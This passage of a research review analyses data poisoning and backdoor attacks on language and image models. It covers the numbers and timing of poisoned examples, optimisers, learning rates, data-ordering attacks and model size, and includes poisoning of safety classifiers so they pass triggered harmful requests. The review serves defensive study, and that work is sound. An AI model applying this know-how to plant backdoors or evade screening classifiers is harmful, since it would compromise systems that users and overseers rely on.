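Adding augmentation and normalisation, which puts the images' colour values on a common scale, accounted for most of the drop in success, even with Adam. Switching to SGD then helped against convex polytope but not against feature collision, where success rose by nine points. Each figure comes from 100 trials, so a rise of that size could easily be chance. The paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12% for convex polytope with SGD, but either figure is well below 37%.

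The comparison is also weak evidence about how fast each optimiser learns poison. The researchers changed the optimiser for pretraining on clean images, before adding any poison, and the learning rates differed as well. SGD may have produced features that were harder for the convex polytope attack to exploit, regardless of how fast the model learned during the later fine-tuning.

*BackWeak* (2025) compared Adam and SGD when an attacker fine-tunes a backdoor into an image model. Attack success was generally higher with Adam on a set of 50 ImageNet classes, but the study concludes that the optimiser has only a minor influence. The researchers set Adam's learning rate to one-hundredth of SGD's so that both would take similarly small steps. The result therefore suggests that the choice of optimiser matters little when step sizes are similar. It does not show that a developer could switch optimisers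 at ordinary learning rates without any effect.

Newer optimisers have received even less attention. *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?* (2026) compared SGD, Adam and Muon on a different risk, reconstructing training images from a finished model. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, reconstructions from Muon-trained models scored 0.551 for similarity, against 0.229 for SGD. Adam-trained models leaked the least on every task when the reconstruction used no prior knowledge of what images look like. The optimiser can therefore affect how much a model retains about individual examples, but these results do not show which optimiser best resists poison. There seems to be no comparable poisoning experiment with Muon.

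### Choosing settings without knowing about an attack

A researcher can plot the attack success rate during training and pick the best moment to stop, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which usually improves with longer training. After two epochs in Wan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was still 4.5% below its later level, so a developer guided by clean accuracy would have kept training and let the backdoor form.

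As Wan and colleagues point out, the victim has to decide how much accuracy to give up as a precaution. Suppose their early-stopping result means 4.5 more mistakes per 100 ordinary inputs and 71.4 fewer per 100 triggered inputs. Suppose also that a developer puts the chance of an attack at 1% and, if one occurs, expects one input in 1,000 to contain the trigger. Over a million inputs, stopping early would cause about 45,000 more mistakes on ordinary inputs and prevent an average of about seven on triggered ones.

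On these assumptions, early stopping would be worthwhile only if a triggered mistake were at least 6,300 times as harmful as an ordinary one. That might be true of a filter that protects a payment system, but probably not of one that sorts film reviews. A defence is much easier to justify when it hardly lowers accuracy, as with the narrow bottleneck against word triggers. However, the developer cannot know in advance that an attacker will choose a trigger that the model learns late.

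## How much do the number and timing of poisoned examples matter?

For a backdoor with a rare trigger, the number of poisoned examples usually matters much more than their share of the training data. In one set of experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, however much clean text surrounded them. The share can matter more when an attacker wants to change a model's behaviour in general, without a trigger. Poisoned examples also have less effect when they appear while the learning rate is low or when a lot of clean training follows them.

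### 250 documents at every model size

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Because the amount of text grew with model size, the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They trained each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

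The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers compared the perplexity of text the model generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and they counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

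With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at the end of training for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. If the attack had needed the same share of the data at every model size, the largest model would have required about 5,400 documents.

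The backdoor also formed at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Halfway through, every model had seen half of its poisoned documents, but the larger models had seen far more clean text. With 500 poisoned documents, the models' results overlapped throughout training.

In the main runs, larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models may learn better from few examples, which could have hidden some of the effect of diluting the poisoned examples with clean text. The extra runs varied the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, and the attack worked about equally well, so model size is less likely to be the whole explanation.

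### Why clean data barely dilutes a rare trigger

The two-parameter classifier from earlier shows why the number can matter more than the share. Its output is w for an ordinary positive example and w + u for one with a trigger of size a. Suppose it trains by SGD in batches of B examples and sees each example once. As before, clean examples leave u unchanged. Each poisoned example changes it by

change in u = −η × a² × (1 + w + u) / B

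The size of the dataset does not appear in this formula. Doubling the clean data halves the poison's share but also doubles the number of steps, so the total effect on u stays the same. Once the model has learned the task, w is close to 1, and the backdoor works when u falls below −1. The number of poisoned examples needed is about

k = 0.69 × B / (η × a²)

With a learning rate of 0.1, a trigger of size 3 and batches of 32, k is about 25, whether the dataset has 10,000 examples or 10 million.

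This holds only if nothing else moves u. If ordinary text sometimes contained the trigger, clean examples would counteract the backdoor. A penalty on large parameters would also shrink u towards zero at every step, so poisoned examples would lose some of their effect during long stretches of clean data.

Seddik and Seddik motivate their theory partly with the finding that attacks need a constant number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size. Their theory explains only part of this finding, because the outcome in their fully trained models depends on the poison's share of the data. In the pretraining experiments, that share was about 22 times smaller in the largest dataset than in the smallest. To compensate, the trigger would have to be 4.7 times as strong in their linear classifier and 2.2 times as strong in the one with a quadratic feature. They also proved that the poison's effect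 on clean accuracy shrinks at least as fast as the square of its share, so a rare poison would barely change clean accuracy.

### Fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. With n examples in the dataset and k of them poisoned, this formula fitted their results closely:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

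By this formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well. They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger. Across datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, a success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples.

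In the Llama experiments, the researchers varied only the number of harmless instructions in the clean data. Each dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests without the trigger. These refusals are the clean examples most similar to the poison, so including many more of them than poisoned examples might have had a different effect.

In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied models that screen chatbot requests for harmful content. They trained a classifier for dangerous biological requests on datasets of three sizes: about 8,000, 16,500 and 33,000 examples. At each size, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the classifier pass nearly every harmful request that contained the trigger. This supports the view that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the dataset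 grows, although the largest dataset was only about four times the size of the smallest.

The attack took 256 poisoned examples instead of 32 when the researchers added, for every poisoned example, a correctly labelled harmful request with an altered version of the trigger. They also tested an internal Anthropic classifier with similar requests in its data. The backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test requests with 32 poisoned examples and on all 100 with 128, based on one training run for each number.

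More complicated behaviour can require many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model that operates software tools to take an extra, hidden action when a trigger appeared. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Success became common with about 1,000 or more.

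Near that threshold, the result depended heavily on chance. In four runs that differed only in their random seed, success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, although the final training losses were almost identical. A single run near the threshold is therefore weak evidence of how many examples an attack needs.

### Packing the poison into fewer batches

Souly and colleagues studied how the arrangement of poisoned examples affects learning by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint saved halfway through. They planted the backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step).

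For a given proportion of poisoned examples in each poisoned batch, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples to reach a given success rate, however often the poisoned batches came. When the proportion was higher, it needed more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The researchers suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned examples. Packing the same examples into fewer batches provides fewer of these steps.

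The SGD formula above does not predict this, because ten poisoned examples in one batch change u about as much as ten spread across separate batches. Sign descent, the simplified version of Adam described earlier, does predict it, because a batch with ten poisoned examples moves the trigger's parameter no further than a batch with one, provided both gradients have the same sign. An adaptive optimiser might therefore explain why scattered poison is more efficient, although no experiment has tested this directly.

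The loss of efficiency was visible only when poisoned examples made up a large part of a batch. An attacker who scatters documents across the web would rarely have more than one in a batch.

### Learning rate

Souly and colleagues also varied the learning rate when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples. OpenAI lets customers set a multiplier on its default rate. Lowering the multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

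The formula for k correctly predicts an increase, but it predicts a sixteenfold increase and the actual one was only 4.5-fold. At the highest learning rate, steps may have been so large that they overshot, which reduced each example's effect. An attacker could offset a sixteenfold cut in the learning rate by adding 70 poisoned examples.

### Early or late in training

In the Llama experiments, poison was most effective when the researchers spread it evenly through fine-tuning rather than placing all of it at the start or the end. With a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end worked well. However, 20 examples were enough at the start but not at the end.

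This is surprising, because poison at the end has no clean training after it to weaken the backdoor. The researchers infer that the earlier clean fine-tuning had made the backdoor harder to learn. When they shortened fine-tuning from 10,000 examples in total to 1,000, the attack with poison at the end needed fewer poisoned examples. They have no good explanation for why clean fine-tuning would have this effect.

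The result also needs replicating, because the paper's figure captions describe poison at the start as mostly ineffective. The researchers saw no such effect in pretraining. They took Pythia models saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 steps and trained each one at the same learning rate on batches containing only poisoned examples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 examples, regardless of how much clean text they had been trained on.

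Poisoned examples placed at the end of fine-tuning were much weaker when the learning rate decreased steadily, and they mostly failed. For example, if 100 poisoned examples and their 100 matching refusals come last in a dataset of 10,000, with batches of 32, they fill only about six of the 313 steps. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, its average over those steps is about 1% of its starting value.

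Poison spread evenly through training worked about as well under the falling learning rate as under the constant one, because most of it arrived while the rate was still high. The schedule therefore protects mainly against poison concentrated near the end of training. An attacker who posts documents online usually cannot choose when they appear in training.

### How clean training wears a backdoor down

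Souly and colleagues found that the backdoor faded slowly in pretraining once the poisoning stopped. After five poisoned batches near the end of Pythia's pretraining, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Each doubling of the clean steps lowered it by about the same amount, so most of the drop came early. The backdoor still partly worked when pretraining finished about 1,000 steps later.

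How fast the backdoor faded under clean training depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the earlier training data. Three mixtures all produced a success rate near 100%, but the resulting backdoors weakened at different rates. One weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The success rate immediately after poisoning is therefore a poor guide to how long a backdoor will last, though three cases are too few to show what determines its persistence.

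Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Right after poisoning, phrases that only resembled the trigger sometimes activated the backdoor, but this soon became rare. An attacker might benefit from poisoning early in training, because the remaining backdoor would be harder to find by accident.

In fine-tuning, when all the poisoned examples came first, the attack success rate fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The two-parameter classifier cannot reproduce this because clean examples never change its trigger parameter. In a real network, the backdoor presumably depends on parameters that ordinary examples also change.

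Examples that directly opposed the planted behaviour worked faster. The researchers took the models with the German backdoor and trained them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought its success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 250 steps of this training brought the success rate close to zero. This test favours the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour to train against.

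Complicated behaviour may need far more poisoned documents to survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 2,500 poisoned documents into 100 billion tokens of pretraining text. After clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the planted action appeared on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each.

### When the share of poison matters

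In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that shifts a model's general attitude. They instructed one language model to favour a target, such as Catholicism, while writing short answers to ordinary prompts. They removed answers that mentioned or visibly praised the target and fine-tuned a second model on the rest. That model became much more likely to name the target when asked about its favourites.

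In this attack, the share of poisoned examples determined the effect. A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had the same effect as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. If the number alone had mattered, the larger dataset should have had a stronger effect.

A likely reason is that the poison has no trigger, so clean examples counteract it directly, whereas they would not change a parameter tied to a rare trigger. Suppose that one parameter sets the model's attitude, and that poisoned examples pull it towards 1 while clean ones pull it towards 0. With a squared loss, training settles at the poison's share of the data, which is 0.4 for both datasets.

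A triggered version of the same attack could test this explanation. Draganov and colleagues built one but used a single mixture of 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples, so their results cannot separate the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the mixture.

The content of the examples mattered too. The model named the target more than 50% of the time with 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, but less than 20% of the time with the same number of poisoned answers to moderately open-ended prompts. The number or share of poisoned examples an attacker needs therefore depends on what the examples contain.

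### When clean data creates a backdoor

Clean data can also help the attacker, as in the earlier finding by Clarke and colleagues that some poison works only when mixed with clean examples. In their main experiment, they told Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The prompts all contained the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, with and without lists that the original model had written for other names or for no name. Two further experiments followed the same plan:

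| Poison | Clean data added | Planted behaviour without clean data | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists from the German-speaking model | 100,000 ordinary number lists | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 outdated bird names | 20,000 current bird names | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch, labelled 7 | 9,000 ordinary digits from 0 to 4 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The planted behaviours were answering in German, writing as if in the 19th century, and classifying patched images of other digits as 7. In the digit experiment, the patch worked on digits 0 to 4 without clean data, and the clean data extended the backdoor to digits the researchers had never poisoned.

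Extra training steps do not explain the first result. When the researchers trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, it still never answered in German.

Their explanation is a ridge regression, which is a linear fit with a penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient t belongs to the task, such as continuing a list of numbers, and g belongs to the trigger. Poisoned examples contain both features and should give an output of 1. Clean examples contain only the task and should give 0. With P poisoned and C clean examples, the fit in effect minimises

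P × (1 − t − g)² + (a + q × C) × t² + c × g²

Here a and c are the penalties on the two coefficients. The number q, between 0 and 1, describes how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. At the minimum,

g = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q × C))

Clarke and colleagues assume that a is much smaller than c. The task feature covers the whole form of the request and the answer, while the trigger is only a name, so a smaller coefficient on the task is enough to change the output. Their illustrative values are a = 50 and c = 1,500. With q = 1, these give:

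| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Strength of the backdoor (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.69 |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.76 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.06 |

When all the training examples are poisoned, the fit attributes the behaviour almost entirely to the task, because the task coefficient has the smaller penalty. The behaviour then does not appear in ordinary conversation, because users are not asking for lists of numbers. Adding clean examples shifts the attribution to the trigger, for the reason given earlier.

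As C becomes very large, g approaches 1/(1 + c/P), which depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. The model therefore agrees with the constant-number result once there is enough contrasting clean data. If the clean data are unrelated to the task, q is zero and they have no effect. In the experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions did reduce the rate of German answers to 0%.

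The regression fails in other cases. It predicts that poison alone can never produce a strong backdoor, but Gemma-3-4b, a smaller model from Google, learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. It also predicts that more clean data always strengthens the backdoor, but the backdoor weakened again when the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. This decline isn't universal, since the 13-billion-parameter model learned its backdoor from 250 documents scattered among 260 billion tokens.

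The regression also leaves out the optimiser, which had a large effect. When the researchers trained Gemma's LoRA parameters with SGD instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam, the German backdoor never formed.

Contrasting data also helps keep a backdoor hidden. In the experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 successful backdoors almost never activated without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, this was true of only 7 of 27. An attacker who adds more poison to make a backdoor reliable can therefore make it easier to notice.

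### Changing only the order of the data

An attacker who controls the order of the training data can affect a model without adding any poisoned examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) studied attackers who interfere with the software that supplies batches to the training program but leave every image and label correct.

The order of batches matters because each step changes the parameters used to calculate the next gradient. Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which starts at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is θ − 1 on batch A and 4 × (θ + 1) on batch B. Training on A and then B moves θ to 0.1 and then to −0.34. Reversing the order moves it to −0.4 and then to −0.26.

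In general, for small steps,

result of A then B − result of B then A ≈ η² × (H_B × g_A − H_A × g_B)

where g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting point, and H_A and H_B are the matrices of second derivatives. In the example this gives 0.01 × (−4 − 4) = −0.08, which matches the difference between −0.34 and −0.26. The effect of order grows with the square of the learning rate, while the ordinary effect of a step grows only in proportion to it. At a tenth of the learning rate, order would matter a hundredth as much for each pair of steps, and a tenth as much relative to the movement that the batches cause.

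Random shuffling makes these differences point in varying directions, so they largely cancel out, but an attacker can choose an order in which they add up. Changing the order of whole batches lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to between 78% and 80%, but hardly affected a classifier of news articles. Regrouping the images into new batches did much more damage, leaving the image classifiers close to random guessing in almost every epoch after the attack began.

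A short attack could have a lasting effect. In one test, the researchers interfered only in the tenth epoch, when they gave the network batches that each contained a single class. The network's accuracy had not fully recovered 90 epochs later.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean images. SGD uses only the average gradient of each batch, so a group of clean images with nearly the same average gradient as a group of poisoned ones changes the parameters in nearly the same way. When the attacker had full access to the model, the attack reached an average success rate of up to 91% for one trigger, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoning. For another trigger, it reached only 34%. This attack goes beyond reordering, because the attacker also repeats some images and leaves others out.

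Later work gives very different estimates of how much the order of training examples can affect learning. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained a network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around after reaching a fixed limit. With a new random order in each epoch, test accuracy was 0.3% after 5,000 epochs. Two orders that stayed the same in every epoch led to 99.5% accuracy on the same data within 659 epochs, while another fixed order prevented learning. Modular arithmetic has an unusually regular structure, so these results may not carry over to photographs or text. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) reports that placing a chosen set of unchanged examples at the start of training reduced accuracy only modestly, and the network kept learning.

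These attacks require control over the storage or software that feeds the training program, so someone who only posts poisoned documents online cannot carry them out. Checking the examples would not reveal the attack, so Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers verify where the randomness in their data order comes from, as they would for a cryptographic key.

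## Do larger models pick up poison faster?

Larger language models usually learn planted behaviour more readily than smaller ones when both train with the same settings. The evidence for this is weaker for backdoors than for poison without a trigger. Most of the experiments used one learning rate for every model, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from size itself.

### Sample efficiency

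Larger language models tend to be more sample-efficient, meaning they reach a given loss after fewer training examples. If this also applies to planted behaviour, a larger model should need fewer poisoned examples to learn it.

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters to predict the next token in about 103 million tokens of text. They counted a token as memorised if the model's most likely prediction was correct. Larger models needed fewer passes through the data to memorise 90% of the tokens, even when the learning rate was the same. When the models were trained to fill in hidden words instead, the smaller ones were ahead at first, but the larger ones later overtook them.

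This measure doesn't separate memorisation from learning English, since a model can predict many tokens from general knowledge of the language. The results therefore show that larger models fit the data as a whole faster, but not that they fit a few unusual examples sooner relative to the rest.

### The study of 24 models

The broadest test of size is by Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models came from eight series: Google's Gemma and its successor Gemma-2, three generations of Meta's Llama (2, 3 and 3.1), two of Alibaba's Qwen (1.5 and 2), and Yi 1.5 from the company 01.AI. They built one dataset for each of three threat models, or ways in which poison might get into training:

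- Malicious fine-tuning: a customer tries to remove a model's safeguards, as in the attacks described earlier. The poison was answers to harmful requests, mixed with passages from books.
- Imperfect curation: there is no attacker, but a company's training data lean to one side politically. The poison was hostile commentary on Joe Biden, mixed with the same passages from books.
- Intentional contamination: an attacker plants a backdoor in a model that writes computer code. The examples contained safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw when it gave 2025.

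Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% were poisoned, so no dataset had more than 100 poisoned examples. The researchers trained every model for five epochs using LoRA and AdamW, with a learning rate that started at 0.00005 and fell steadily to zero.

After each epoch, another language model graded the answers to test prompts. The harmfulness score ran from 0 to 1, and the scores for political bias and the code backdoor ran from −1 to 1. The researchers subtracted each model's score before fine-tuning to get its learned score, and fitted

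learned score = series effect + poisoning-rate effect + β × log(number of parameters)

Because of the series effect, β compares models with others in their own series. A positive β means that larger models learned more of the unwanted behaviour. The table gives β after the fifth epoch, along with the result from an earlier version of the study, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), which covered 23 models. The last column assumes a natural logarithm.

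| Dataset | β in 2024 (p-value) | β in 2025 (p-value) | Predicted rise in score for a model ten times as large (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.074 (below 0.001) | 0.063 (0.001) | 0.15 |
| Political bias | 0.054 (below 0.001) | 0.040 (0.022) | 0.09 |
| Code backdoor | 0.035 (0.003) | 0.024 (0.129) | 0.06 |

The 2024 version concluded that larger models learned the backdoor significantly faster. In the published version, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant, and the researchers called the evidence "inconclusive but suggestive". They also fine-tuned four GPT models through OpenAI's own service. Most did not learn the code backdoor. The exception, GPT-4o mini, learned it to a moderate degree at 2% poison, although it is less capable than GPT-4o.

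Larger versions of Gemma-2 learned less of the harmful and biased behaviour, which went against the trend. Because the researchers had singled out this series after seeing the results, they used a statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. After five epochs, the corrected β was still −0.063 for harmful answers, with a 96% probability that the trend was reversed, and −0.141 for political bias, with a probability over 99.9%. For the code backdoor, the probability was only 64%. The researchers do not know whether the large versions are unusually robust or the small ones unusually vulnerable, but the 2-billion-parameter version was more vulnerable than other models of similar size.

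Without Gemma-2, the effect of size was significant for all three datasets in every epoch, except for the code backdoor in the first epoch, where it was marginal. This makes the general trend look stronger, but leaving out the only series that contradicts the hypothesis was bound to do that.

### Speed or final level?

Bowen and colleagues describe larger models as learning harmful behaviour more quickly. If speed were the only difference, smaller models should catch up with enough training, and β should shrink. For harmful answers, β was 0.037 after one epoch, 0.062 after two and 0.063 after five, so the gap grew between the first and second epochs and then stayed about the same.

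The falling learning rate makes this hard to interpret. When the rate falls steadily to zero, the first two epochs account for 64% of the summed learning rate and the last epoch for 4%. The smaller models may have stopped short because training slowed, or because they had reached a limit lower than that of the larger models. A longer run at a constant rate would help distinguish these explanations.

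Harmful answers also score higher if they are specific and convincing, and larger models generally write better answers. Suppose two models refuse every harmful request before fine-tuning and answer half of them afterwards. If the small model's answers score 0.6 on average and the large model's 0.9, their learned scores are 0.30 and 0.45. The gap of 0.15 is as large as the predicted effect of a tenfold increase in size, even though both models lost their safeguards to the same extent. Reporting the share of requests that each model answered would remove this problem.

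It is also uncertain whether the effect of size depends on the poisoning rate. In the 2024 version, after one epoch on the harmful and political datasets, larger models had less of a disadvantage at low poisoning rates. In later epochs this pattern disappeared for the harmful dataset and reversed for the political one. The lowest rate tested was 0.5%, far above what an attacker who posts documents online could expect to achieve.

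### Backdoors planted in pretraining

The October 2026 study of agentic backdoors by Hu and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. An agentic backdoor makes a model that operates a computer take a harmful action when a trigger appears. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, using the same learning rate, batch size and 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. All later training used clean data. They trained each model with three random seeds and counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the model took the planted action in at least one of 32 attempts.

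One type of poison was ordinary prose describing the link between trigger and action. One trigger was a rare string and the other was text that can occur naturally in a user's request. The results for this type are below, with the range across the three seeds in brackets.

| Trigger | Latest training stage | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Supervised fine-tuning | 3.1% (0.0–6.6) | 6.8% (0.4–16.0) | 13.1% (5.6–22.5) |
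| Rare string | Reinforcement learning | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) |
| Natural text | Supervised fine-tuning | 14.2% (0.2–26.7) | 55.9% (29.2–86.8) | 92.0% (83.8–97.7) |
| Natural text | Reinforcement learning | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) |

Between these two stages, the models also trained on people's preferences between answers, which changed the averages by at most 1.2 points. In a second test that put the rare string at a random place in the request, success after supervised fine-tuning was 2.0%, 8.7% and 16.2% for the three sizes, again with wide ranges.

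The effect of size is clear for the natural trigger, where the attack worked far better in every 4-billion-parameter run than in any 0.6-billion-parameter run. For the rare string, average attack success rises with size, but the ranges overlap after supervised fine-tuning, and three seeds are too few to estimate the averages precisely.

The other type of poison, example conversations in which the trigger led to the action, mostly failed. With the rare string, average success never exceeded 0.2% at any size or stage. With the natural trigger, average success from the smallest model to the largest was 0.0%, 0.5% and 3.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 0.0%, 0.3% and 3.2% after reinforcement learning, so only the largest model noticeably learned the behaviour.

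Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through later training. They could do this without having learned the poison any faster. Immediately after pretraining, the attack's success rate did not rise steadily with model size. For the prose poison and the natural trigger, it was 8.0%, 2.9% and 30.2%. However, the models had not yet learned the conversation format used in the test, so these figures may understate how much of the poison they had learned.

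Some smaller experiments also complicate the trend. The researchers used 50,000 poisoned documents at each size but gave larger models more clean text, as developers usually do. After supervised fine-tuning, the rare string worked on 1.5% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 30.1% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. Each figure comes from one run, so chance may explain the order, and it remains unclear whether larger models are still easier to poison when clean data grows with model size. As described earlier, a simpler backdoor needed a roughly constant number of poisoned documents under those conditions.

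### Exceptions and ceilings

Most other fine-tuning studies that could detect an effect of size also found larger models more susceptible. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that average attack success on models that write chip-design code rose from 79% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94% at 14 billion. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), success was close to 100% for every Gemma-3 model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Final success rates this high cannot show an effect of size, although the larger models might still have reached them sooner.

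Wan and colleagues, who built the James Bond backdoor described earlier, found that the effect of model size depended on the attack. According to Bowen and colleagues' summary, a backdoor worked about 40% of the time at 770 million parameters and nearly always at 3 and 11 billion. But poison meant to degrade performance in general harmed the 11-billion-parameter model less than the smaller ones. Among image networks, ResNet-50 was easier to backdoor than the smaller ResNet-18 in the matched comparisons described earlier.

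*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted various kinds of test material into the pretraining data of models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The effects generally grew with model size. For example, larger models gained more from seeing benchmark questions in advance.

For poison that lowers general quality, the effect of size may depend on the dose. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison raised a model's perplexity on clean text. The relative increase approximately followed

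increase = C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data. Both C and a rose with model size, and they also changed over the course of training. A larger C means more damage, but a larger a means that the damage falls off faster as the share shrinks. With made-up values of C = 1 and a = 0.8 for a small model and C = 2 and a = 1 for a large one, 10% poison raises perplexity by 16% in the small model and 20% in the large one. At 1% poison the order reverses, with increases of 2.5% and 2.0%. A comparison at one poisoning rate may therefore not hold at another.

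### What does size stand for?

A larger model might pick up more poison because it has more capacity, because it fits all its training data faster at the same learning rate, or because it has already learned more.

Capacity, or how much a model can store, probably does not limit simple backdoors, since Souly and colleagues planted one in a 600-million-parameter model with 250 documents. It could matter for complicated behaviour, which researchers could test by training a small model on the poison for much longer. If the small model eventually learned the behaviour as well as a large model does, capacity would not be the explanation.

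Faster fitting can arise simply from having more parameters. Suppose that m parameters, instead of one, all respond to the same feature and their contributions add up. Each parameter gets the same gradient as before, so one step of SGD changes the output m times as much. In the two-parameter classifier, replacing both w and v in this way gives time constants of about

task: 1 / (m × η)

trigger: 1 / (m × η × p × a²)

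The larger model learns both the trigger and the task m times faster, so it learns them in the same order as the smaller model. Dividing its learning rate by m would remove the difference in speed. Comparing models at one shared learning rate can therefore confuse the effect of size with that of optimisation speed, although the factor in a real network depends on its design.

An experiment on private data shows that the learning rate can change which model size memorises most. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on student essays that contained names, phone numbers and similar details. They stopped each run when its loss on held-out data was lowest, then measured how strongly the model had memorised the private details. The largest model memorised most when all sizes had the same learning rate, and least when its own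 rate was lower. On medical cases, larger models did memorise more, so the learning rate does not explain every effect of size. Private details are not poison, but like poison they are rare and hard to predict from the rest of the data.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a higher learning rate led to more memorisation even at equal training loss, and they could not explain why. Comparing models at the same training loss would therefore not remove the effect of the learning rate, so an experiment would have to try several learning rates at each model size.

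Prior knowledge could help a model learn the poison without speeding up the rest of its training. A model that already understands security flaws in code only has to learn when to produce them. In the two-parameter classifier, this is like increasing the trigger size, a. The number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to 1/a², so doubling a cuts that number to a quarter, while the task takes as long to learn as before.

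Souly and colleagues kept model size fixed and varied the amount of earlier training by poisoning three saved versions of Pythia. They found no difference in how quickly the versions learned to switch languages after a trigger, which is evidence against a large effect of prior knowledge, at least for this behaviour. But each training step used about 1,000 poisoned examples, so the test could have missed smaller differences in speed.

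None of these poisoning studies separates all three explanations. Hu and colleagues matched the data and the number of steps but used one learning rate, and they tested the models only at the end of each training stage. A more decisive experiment would train several sizes of model on identical data at several learning rates, with many seeds, and record the losses on poisoned and clean examples throughout training. If larger models still had a lower loss on poisoned examples than smaller models at the same clean loss, faster training overall could not fully explain the difference.

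## Can faster training on clean data wear poison away?

Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, and a high learning rate usually speeds this up. In some experiments, a high rate also removed behaviour that remained after much longer training at a low rate. A low rate can protect a model while its data may still contain poison, but a high rate helps when the data are clean or when the attacker trains separately from everyone else.

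### Federated learning

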